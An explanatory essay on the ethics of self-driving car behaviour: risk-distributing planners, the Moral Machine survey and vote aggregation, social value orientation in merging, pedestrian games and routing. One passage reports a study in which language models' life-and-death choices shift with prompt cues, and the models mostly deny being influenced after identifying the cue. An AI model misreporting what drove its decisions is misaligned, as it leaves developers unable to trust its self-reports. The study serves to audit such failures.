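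The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. The government began collecting evidence for the statement in June 2025 and planned to put the full system into operation in the second half of 2027. This overall standard does not by itself determine how a manufacturer divides the remaining risk among road users. A car that greatly reduced deaths among its passengers could raise overall safety while making pedestrians slightly less safe.

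### Whether such crashes should guide design

Leaving these dilemmas out of the law has a practical defence. Most of the debate borrows from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that this is a poor model for engineers because a car will rarely be in such a situation or be able to recognise one. By the time it recognises one, it may not have enough control left to choose whom to hit. A car that detects ten pedestrians early enough to compare the possible deaths can usually brake instead. De Freitas and colleagues would rather test whether cars drive with ordinary common sense.

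Johannes Himmelreich has also argued that designers should worry less about trolley cases and more about everyday situations, such as crosswalks and left turns. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* describes this as a minority position among philosophers and assumes that cars will sometimes face real dilemmas. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) treats the usefulness of comparing self-driving car accidents to trolley cases as still disputed.

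The objection is convincing for crashes where someone is certain to die, and it weakens the case for any rule written only for those crashes. But the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich notes in *Autonomous driving* that cars also shift smaller risks between road users in ordinary traffic, whenever they brake or choose how much distance to keep.

Suppose a fleet passes cyclists ten billion times a year. If its cars stay slightly closer to the cyclist and further from oncoming traffic, each pass might raise the cyclist's chance of dying by one in 100 million and lower the passengers' combined risk by half as much. Nobody would notice the difference on a single trip, but over a year about 100 more cyclists and 50 fewer passengers would die. These invented numbers show how a preference for passengers could increase total deaths even if no car ever faced a trolley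 case.

### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into software at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Their planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
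3. It gives each path in the best available level a cost.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost, then starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the chance of serious injury in American crash data, with separate estimates for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It depends mainly on how much the crash changes a person's speed and on which part of the vehicle is hit. The lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, the formula gives a speed change of 9.4 metres per second for the cyclist and 0.6 for the car. The planner ignores age,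 sex and other personal characteristics, as German law requires.

If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind the cyclist. The car may choose a path above this limit only if no path stays within it, and then it considers only risk, not comfort or travel time. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a figure for the maximum, but they note that speed limits already imply a judgement about how much risk a society will accept in exchange for mobility.

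Below the limit, the cost of a path combines travel time, comfort and risk, and the risk part applies four further principles:

- **Total risk:** the planner adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of people, so a lower average is better.
- **Equality:** it adds a cost for differences between people's risks.
- **The worst-off:** it adds a cost for the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely that harm is.
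- **Responsibility:** it gives somewhat less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. It also assigns some responsibility to motor vehicles for their mass. The weight never falls to zero.

The principles can favor different paths. Suppose that on path A, the passenger's risk is 1 in a million and a cyclist's is 5 in a million, while on path B the passenger's is 3 and the cyclist's is 3.5. Path A has the lower average risk (3 against 3.25), and a car that considered only its passenger would choose it too. But the gap between the two people's risks is 4 on path A and 0.5 on path B. If the car gives the average and the gap equal weight and considers nothing else, they add up to 7 for path A and 3.75 for path B. It therefore chooses path B, accepting a slightly higher total risk to protect the cyclist.

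The equality term can favor a path that puts one person at greater risk and helps no one. On a path C where both people's risk is 5 in a million, the average is 5 and the gap is zero, so path C ranks above path A, even though it raises the passenger's risk fivefold without making the cyclist any safer. Fehr and Schmidt thought it implausible that people would throw away money just to reduce their own lead, and few passengers would want their car to sacrifice their safety for the same reason. Giving equality less than half the weight of average risk prevents this.

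Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight when they tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put much less risk on other road users than the selfish one did, especially on cyclists and pedestrians. The risk to the car was similar under both, which suggests that needless increases like path C were not a large problem in practice.

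The evidence from simulated accidents is weaker. It broadly confirmed the pattern, but cyclists and pedestrians suffered about the same harm under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The accidents are still a more independent test than the estimated risks, which come from the same model that guides the planner. The simulated road users also did not react to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility principle. That principle is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop, and a simulation can test this only if its pedestrians respond to the car.

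TUM (2023) planned to test the software on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from the car's perspective and minimising it from other road users' perspectives.

Someone must still choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on them, but also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might set them differently. If individuals could set them, owners would have the same reason as before to favour themselves, though the risks at stake would be smaller. The simulations suggest that owners would give up little safety under a common setting, since the car's own risk was about the same whether or not it took everyone else's risk into account.

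## The Moral Machine: crash preferences from millions of people

If a car needs weights for the people it might harm, one way to choose those weights is to ask the public. The Moral Machine website does this through a game. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions made on the site by people in 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Another team then turned answers from the site into a procedure that a car could use to decide whom to hit.

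### How the website worked

Users saw 13 crashes per session. In each one, a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and two pictures showed who would die if it stayed on course and who would die if it swerved. Users clicked the outcome they preferred. In one scenario, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Swerving would kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

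Awad and colleagues wanted to test nine preferences at once, such as whether people would rather save five lives than one. An ordinary survey can test one or two at a time. The nine factors can combine into millions of scenarios, so the researchers needed far more answers than an ordinary survey could supply.

| Factor | Whom users tended to spare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Strong |
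| Number | More people over fewer | Strong |
| Age | The young over the elderly | Strong |
| Law | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Moderate |
| Social status | Higher over lower | Clear but weaker than age |
| Fitness | The fit over the less fit | Clear but weaker than age |
| Gender | Women over men | Clear but weaker than age |
| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| Action | Whoever lives if the car stays on course | Weak |

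Some scenarios also included doctors, criminals or pregnant women, mostly to make the game less repetitive.

### What the average effects mean

Awad and colleagues measure each preference as a difference between two probabilities, which they call an average marginal component effect. For age, the probability that users spared young characters minus the probability that they spared elderly ones is 0.49, averaged over everything else that varied between scenarios. When the choice is between young and elderly characters, sparing one group means killing the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Users therefore spared the young about 75 per cent of the time.

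This average doesn't show how opinion is divided. Users would produce it either if each of them spared the young in three cases out of four, or if half of them always spared the young and the other half picked at random. A car that followed the average would behave the same way in both cases, even though half the public doesn't care about age in the second.

### Who played

Awad and colleagues describe their sample as self-selected. The site offered ten languages, but the sample included only people who had internet access and were willing to judge who should die in hypothetical crashes.

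The 492,921 players who completed an optional survey reported their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. None of these characteristics made a sizeable difference to any of the nine preferences, and no group leaned the opposite way from the rest. For instance, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly. An excess of young or educated players would therefore have distorted the averages only slightly. But the survey can't show how players differ from people who never visited the site.

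Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues computed the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, which left out 103 of the 233 countries and territories. They then used an algorithm that groups countries with similar scores, and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan and other countries in the Far East, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
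- **Southern:** Latin America, France, and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. Users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because people there see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it.

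A worldwide average may therefore suit few of the countries in it. It also depends on where the respondents live. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so if every respondent counts equally, the country with the most respondents has over 4,400 times the influence of the country with the fewest.

### From answers to a decision procedure

Awad and colleagues set out to describe what people want. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million of the site's comparisons, from 1.3 million users, to automate the choice. Their procedure has four steps:

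1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each person's answers to build a model that predicts their preference between any two outcomes.
3. Average these models into a single one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, choose the outcome that the averaged model scores highest.

The car would use the procedure only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

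Each voter's model is a list of weights for 23 features of an outcome, such as how many girls or elderly men would die and whether they were crossing legally. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The model allows for inconsistent answers. If two outcomes have equal scores, the voter is equally likely to choose either. If one is ahead by 1 point, the voter chooses it 84 per cent of the time, and if it is ahead by 2 points, 98 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues find the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

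Consider an invented dilemma in which the car kills one child if it stays on course and two elderly people if it swerves. Three voters have these weights:

| | Weight per elderly death | Weight per child's death | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Chance of choosing to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 84% |
| Voter 2 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 69% |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −5 | −5 | −2 | 0.1% |
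| Averaged model | −1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2 | |

The averaged model gives swerving the higher score, so the car kills the two elderly people. But if the three voter models voted on this dilemma directly, staying would win with 51 per cent. Voter 3's large weight shifts the average more than a single vote could.

Noothigattu and colleagues accept such mismatches because a car in an emergency can't run 1.3 million models but can compute one score per outcome almost instantly. They also prove that many common voting rules, when applied to the averaged model, would all pick the outcome with the highest score, so a designer doesn't have to choose among those rules. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a vote of the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

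These figures test only the averaging. They don't show whether the individual models are right, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million users would have chosen in the test dilemmas. Each user gave only about 14 answers, fewer than the 23 weights in each model. In simulations with invented voters, models built from 30 answers per voter picked the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and models built from 100 answers 92.4 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters, and report that later work improved the predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

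They also admit that the features are open to dispute. The features include gender and profession but not the probability or severity of harm, so the procedure cannot help determine how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine required users to choose one of two groups, so a user who thought that gender should not matter still had to kill either the men or the women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this affected the results. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and gave about half of them the same forced choice. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, with 87.7 per cent choosing to save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent did so when the choice was between men and women.

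People might have picked this option only because it did not mention killing. In a second study with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent). But 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

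In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One used only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also used personal traits such as age and gender. The car that ignored personal traits received 89.9 per cent of the votes.

In reply, the Moral Machine's creators pointed out that users who agreed to a further exercise had a similar option. They could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning that both groups should be treated equally. This weakens the complaint that the site never let people express a preference for equality. But the slider did not describe equal treatment in words, as Bigman and Gray's option did, and the average effects still came from the forced choices.

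The two sets of answers need not conflict. Someone can believe that cars should ignore gender and still save the woman when a game demands a choice. This becomes a problem when a designer treats the forced answer as an instruction. The models that Noothigattu and colleagues built give gender a weight whether a voter believes that women's lives matter more or was just breaking a tie, and the car would act on that weight in either case.

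### How averaging can override a minority

Even if every weight were accurate, people who disagreed with most others might have little influence on the average. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study this with a simplified population in which the majority share one set of weights and the minority share another. Doubling all of a voter's weights doesn't change how the voter ranks outcomes, so the paper treats each set as an arrow and uses only its direction. All arrows have the same length, so nobody can gain extra influence through large weights the way voter 3 did.

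The angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 0 degrees they agree on everything, and at 180 degrees they disagree on everything. If both groups report their preferences honestly, the share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30 per cent, the formula gives these results:

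| Angle between the groups | Share of choices in dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and it loses most heavily when the groups disagree about most things.

Dishonest reports make matters worse for the minority. The majority can exaggerate its view, tilting its reported arrow away from the minority's so that the average matches the majority's true preference. Against a minority of 30 per cent, a tilt of at most about 25 degrees is enough. The minority can exaggerate too, but it is too small to undo this. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute at any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no equilibrium, and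 each keeps adjusting to the other. They argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate if each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

How much this matters for cars depends on how much real groups disagree. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested several voting rules on the Moral Machine data, using a preference model for each country. A combined model performed much like ordinary approval voting, which suggests that the combined model leans towards majority opinion. But the test used outcomes selected for high disagreement, because randomly chosen ones usually produced very similar preferences across countries. When people answer honestly and disagree only slightly, the minority loses little, as the first row of the table shows.

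Honest answers are harder to count on when they affect how cars are programmed. Players of the Moral Machine had no reason to exaggerate because their answers had no consequences. If carmakers announced that they would use the next round of answers to program their cars, pedestrian groups and motoring clubs would have a reason to coach their members on how to respond.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives to averaging people's weights. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one person drawn at random, the rule mentioned earlier, also gives people no reason to lie, and it would give the minority its proportional share of disputes. But one stranger's opinion could then decide who dies, and if the system drew a new person for each crash, two identical crashes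 could end differently. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any voting rule alone can settle such conflicts, and want people to debate them as well.

### Whether a popular preference is a right one

Even a fair vote could produce an immoral rule. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Noah Goodall, a research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, objects that the public's answers include unethical choices such as saving dogs over criminals. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the site had made people choose between Black and white victims. The results might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would take that to mean people want racist cars.

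Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting as a fallback. Philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, so a car has to act on some approximation, and society's views are one candidate. The researchers also cite the hope that averaging will cancel individual moral mistakes. It can when people err in different directions, but it won't remove a prejudice that most voters share, however many people vote.

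Awad and colleagues make the more modest claim that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy, but that people's willingness to buy self-driving cars and tolerate them on the road will depend on whether they find the rules acceptable. A government that refuses to favour children, as the German ban on weighing personal traits requires, should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. This is a good reason to know what the public thinks, though it doesn't require anyone to program the averaged preferences into a car.

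The law can also limit which preferences count. A designer could remove age, gender, fitness and status from the voters' models but still include how many people are at risk. The resulting car would be close to the one that 89.9 per cent of participants chose in Bigman and Gray's third study.

### How language models compare

Researchers have since given Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some configurations were the same model with extended reasoning switched on or off. Takemoto gave most configurations 10,000 dilemmas, but gave those with extended reasoning only 5,000 because they took longer to answer.

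For each configuration, Takemoto computed the same nine average effects that Awad and colleagues computed for people. He then calculated a single distance from the human average by subtracting the human effect from the model's effect for each factor, squaring the nine differences, adding them and taking the square root.

Larger models tended to be closer to the human average. The distance is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounts for only half of the variation (R² = 0.50), and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates for the size of proprietary models. Extended reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones. Release date made no detectable difference once he allowed for size and reasoning, but 95 per cent of the models came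 out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

Takemoto describes the result as a scaling law for moral judgement. That term overstates what the distance measures, because the distance treats all departures of the same size from the human average as equally bad. Suppose that one model matches the average on eight factors but ignores age, as German law requires of a car. Its age effect is 0 instead of 0.49, so its distance is 0.49. Another model matches on everything except the number of lives, where its effect is 0.49 too low. Its distance is also 0.49, although it gives much less weight to how many people die.

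The target also has the flaws of the data behind it. A model that treated men and women equally, as Bigman and Gray's participants did, would move further from the Moral Machine average. Takemoto notes that most of the data came from Western countries and that the average is not a universal moral standard. He also says that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance from the average leads to better decisions in practice.

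### How context changes a model's choices

A model's distance from the human average is informative only if its choices are stable, and they often depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness.

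Each model answered the question with no cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with a matching cue favouring the other. Most cues were single sentences, such as a claim that respondents to a recent survey had preferred one group or that the user would be happy if the model favoured it. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15.0 percentage points. Repeating the question without a cue changed it by only 1.1 points, so chance explains little of the effect.

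Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. In one comparison, DeepSeek with reasoning saved six old people over five young ones by default. When a cue urged it to save the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. Such reversals made up 17.7 per cent of the statistically significant effects in these life-and-death choices. Blandfort and colleagues then asked models whether the prompt contained anything meant to influence them. In 78 per cent of the trials with significant reversals, across this task and a test of social stereotypes, the model identified the cue but denied that the cue had changed its choice. A developer therefore can't rely on asking the model to find the problem.

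A model that chooses evenly between two groups isn't necessarily impartial either. In 44.4 per cent of the cases where a model had shown no clear preference, contextual cues moved it significantly more easily towards one group than towards the other. Reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and stated user preferences, but greatly strengthened the effect of showing the model three examples in which someone saved the smaller group.

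The averaged formula that Noothigattu and colleagues built isn't affected by this kind of pressure. It receives only the features of the two outcomes, so a passenger's plea can't change the scores. Anyone can also read the weight it gives to a child or an elderly man. A language model might consider circumstances that the 23 features leave out, but because it responds to context, an irrelevant sentence can also change which people it saves.

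## Merging, yielding and choosing routes

On almost every trip, a self-driving car can save its passengers some time by delaying someone else, whereas crashes that force it to choose whom to hit are rare. It can close a gap so that another car can't merge, or join a road that is already full. Because a fleet's cars make such choices all day, other road users can learn how they behave and respond to it.

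### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe how people weigh their own reward against someone else's with a measure called social value orientation. It takes the form of an angle, φ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use it in a utility function for drivers:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other driver's reward

The reward can include delay, comfort, progress and distance from other cars. Some angles have names:

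| Orientation | Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on the other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Ben wants to merge in front of Anna, and slowing down would delay her by 2 seconds and save him 6. If she is egoistic, she keeps her speed, but if she is prosocial, she gives his time the same weight as her own and lets him in. Her choice switches at an angle of about 18 degrees, where she gives his reward a third of the weight of her own. A competitive driver would keep Ben out even if letting him in didn't delay her, because she counts his loss as her gain.

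Unlike in Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, the weights here don't depend on who is better off. This makes the formula easy to compute, but it also means a prosocial driver keeps giving way to someone who never gives way in return.

### Estimating the angle from traffic

Schwarting and colleagues mainly use the angle to predict what human drivers will do. A self-driving car that needs to turn left across oncoming traffic can wait for a long gap, but one may never come on a busy road. A human driver would watch for an oncoming car that slows down to let them through. Overcautious cars can also be dangerous. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving self-driving cars in California. In 57 per cent of these crashes, a human driver hit the self-driving car from behind, often because it did something the driver did not expect.

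Their method treats traffic as a game in which each driver chooses the best path given what the others are doing. To learn what drivers find rewarding, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's behaviour. The car computes the path that another driver would take at each of several angles and compares these paths with the one the driver actually takes. It treats an angle as more probable when its path is a closer match. The car repeats the comparison as it drives and plans its own path using the latest estimate.

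They tested the predictions on 92 merges from recordings of US Highway 101. The baseline method treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. If its squared error in predicting a car's position counts as 100, the other methods had these errors:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 100 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 94.7 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 82.1 |
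| Game with an angle updated during the interaction | 75.3 |

Schwarting and colleagues therefore report a 25 per cent improvement. Part of it comes from treating traffic as a game at all, since the updated angle reduces the error by only about a fifth compared with a game in which everyone is egoistic. The rewards came from the same highway recordings as the merges, so we cannot tell from these figures how well the method would work on city streets or in another country.

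An updated angle beats the best fixed one, which suggests that the angle does not simply reflect a driver's personality. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at first and left too little room. A few seconds later this driver dropped back and looked prosocial, then closed the gap again once the other car was in. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers tended to be more competitive than the others. Merging drivers may care less about other people at that moment, but they also have fewer options because their lane is about to end, and a model could misclassify their urgency as competitiveness.

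The estimates also depend on having relevant behavior to observe. In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80 degrees, the car's estimate was poor until the two cars had to react to each other. It then quickly approached the true value, but drifted away again after the merge. A car therefore learns whether a driver will cooperate only once the two are already interacting.

### Choosing the car's own angle

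The same formula can control the self-driving car. Schwarting and colleagues say users could set the formula's angle, or it could change with the situation, such as by becoming more competitive during a merge. They also suggest a prosocial angle may be desirable in a cooperative car. These proposals can conflict. A car that copies human drivers will be easier for them to predict, but it will also copy their selfishness.

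*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) observes that human drivers range from selfish to altruistic, and proposes relying on the self-driving cars to improve traffic for everyone. In its merging scenario, the goal is to let a car join safely while all vehicles together travel as far as possible. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) builds the angle into the reward from which each car learns, replacing a single driver's reward with the combined reward of the other vehicles. It reports that the best angle for traffic as a whole lies between pure egoism and pure altruism.

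### Cars that people know will yield

A prosocial car is easy to exploit because it maximizes the total points of both players, regardless of how they are split. Suppose the other player defects in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10. The total is 100 points if the prosocial machine cooperates and 50 if it defects, so it cooperates, and the other player gets 90 of the 100 points. An inequality-averse machine would defect, since both players would then get 25.

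With pedestrians, the problem arises even if the car has no social preferences, because it has to avoid hitting people. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the street as a game of chicken. Each side would like the other to give way, but both would rather give way than collide. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in this model yields to a human driver but walks out in front of a self-driving car, knowing that it will follow the law and cannot be drunk or distracted.

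A safer car loses this game because pedestrians have more reason to step out in front of a car that is more likely to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anna considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as waiting for a car to pass. She will step out if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. She will therefore wait for a human driver who is distracted once in every 1,000 crossings, but step out in front of a self-driving car that fails to stop once in a million.

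Millard-Ball expects this disadvantage to slow self-driving cars in cities and perhaps discourage people from using them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. But according to UC Santa Cruz, he also thinks the change could help create neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians. Whether the exploitation does harm overall depends on how busy the street is. If Anna saves 10 seconds by stopping a car with one person in it for 5 seconds, the two of them save 5 seconds overall. If she saves the same 10 seconds by stopping a queue of 20 cars for 5 seconds each, the people in the cars lose at least 100 seconds in total.

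The prediction depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that while human-driven and self-driving cars share the road, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart may wait. The model also allows for other deterrents, such as fines. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats exploiting a cautious car as a trade-off in which punishment and other people's expectations can outweigh the time saved.

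Laboratory games support the worry that people treat cooperative machines worse than cooperative people. Across nine experiments, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that participants in social dilemmas were less inclined to cooperate with an AI agent than with a human. This may partly depend on whether a person loses out. In an online experiment with 1,198 people, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that participants were considerably kinder to a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. A car with a visible passenger might therefore get better treatment than an empty robotaxi, although the experiment did not involve traffic.

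Making the car more altruistic is unlikely to help it win cooperation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that language-model agents could win as much cooperation as humans do if they behaved fairly, but not if they behaved selfishly or altruistically. A car could treat other drivers fairly by letting one car merge and then keeping its place. It can't do the same with pedestrians, because it can't credibly threaten to hit them.

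Automation can also change how considerate human drivers are. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a game where their interests partly conflicted. Automatic braking made participants more willing to give way, but other kinds of driver assistance may not have the same benefit, since the title also refers to the collapse of reciprocity.

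### Choosing between two roads

A car's route usually affects people who never encounter it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city every morning, by either a ring road or a bridge. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 60 minutes if all the cars use it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion.

A selfish driver always takes the bridge, because it is never slower than the ring road. All 1,000 cars therefore take it, and everyone spends 60 minutes. If the cars split evenly, the 500 on the ring road take 60 minutes and the 500 on the bridge take 30, for an average of 45, the lowest possible. With 500 cars on the bridge, one more would save its own passengers 30 minutes but delay each of the other 500 cars by 0.06 minutes, a total of 30 minutes.

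A regulator could produce the even split by having half the cars programmed to take the ring road. Passengers in these considerate cars would spend 60 minutes travelling, the same as when every car was selfish, while everyone else would spend 30. They would make the shorter trips possible without benefiting themselves, and any one of them could save about 30 minutes by changing the car's setting.

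Suppose instead that every car has the same social value orientation and counts the total delay it causes to others. The results depend on the angle:

| Angle of every car | Share of cars on the bridge | Time on the bridge | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 30° | 63% | 38 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 45° | 50% | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 60° | 37% | 22 minutes | 46 minutes |
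| 90° | 0% | – | 60 minutes |

Purely altruistic cars all leave the bridge free for one another, so they do as badly as purely selfish ones. The average is lowest at 45 degrees. This fits the finding that the best angle for merging lies between the extremes, though in real traffic it may be some way from 45 degrees.

Even at the best angle, half the passengers spend twice as long on the road as the rest. The cars could take turns, so that each uses the bridge every other day and everyone averages 45 minutes. But an owner who could override the schedule would use the bridge every day and average 30 minutes. A bridge toll that drivers value as much as 30 minutes of their time would remove the incentive to override the schedule, and the city could return the revenue to all the travellers.

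A company that runs many cars has a selfish reason to spread them out, since its cars delay one another. Suppose a company runs 500 of the 1,000 cars and cares only about its own passengers' total travel time, while the other drivers are selfish. Its best plan is to send 250 cars by each road. The bridge then takes 45 minutes, the company's passengers average 52.5 minutes, and the average for everyone is 48.75. This achieves three quarters of the possible saving without any social preference. However, the company's customers travel 7.5 minutes longer on average than people who drive themselves over the bridge. Some customers may leave as a result, and a smaller fleet gains less from spreading out its cars.

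### Programming a car in advance

The people in the examples so far have fixed preferences, which they pass on to their cars. But people may choose differently when they instruct a machine than when they act for themselves. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) tested this with social dilemmas about cars.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment. The researchers recruited 96 Americans online, and each played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with three other people. The participants imagined being in a stopped car and decided whether to use the air conditioning, which would make them comfortable but harm the environment. Half decided on the spot, and the others programmed the decision into a self-driving car beforehand. Everyone went through the scenario ten times without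 communicating. Those who programmed a car were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off.

Later experiments repeated the result, with 1,225 volunteers in total, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019). The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars, and it did not depend on whether the other players were cooperative. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that it did not depend on participants' social values either. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation when participants programmed a car in advance.

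De Melo and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people who act through human intermediaries tend to become more selfish. Their explanation is that programming makes the immediate reward less prominent, so people think more about the wider consequences. If this is right, planning ahead may matter more than using a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes a related study by de Melo in which people became fairer both when they programmed a machine and when they simply stated in advance what they would do in every situation.

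Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest another reason: programming an agent commits people to their plan. In their experiment, groups of six had ten rounds to put at least 120 units into a common account. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. A group that missed the target had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything its members had left. A player who gave nothing could keep all 40 units if the other five gave 24 each, so the temptation to free-ride was strong.

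| Who made the contributions | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people chose from a list | 13 of 15 |
| Agents that people configured | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Delegation seems to have helped, but with so few groups the difference could easily be due to chance. The mixed groups, which resemble roads that human drivers share with machines, did barely better than groups of people alone. In mixed groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more.

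Commitment can't be the whole explanation for de Melo's result. In one of his experiments, participants could change their program at any time, and they still cooperated more than people who decided on the spot.

### Delegating to a machine that can cheat

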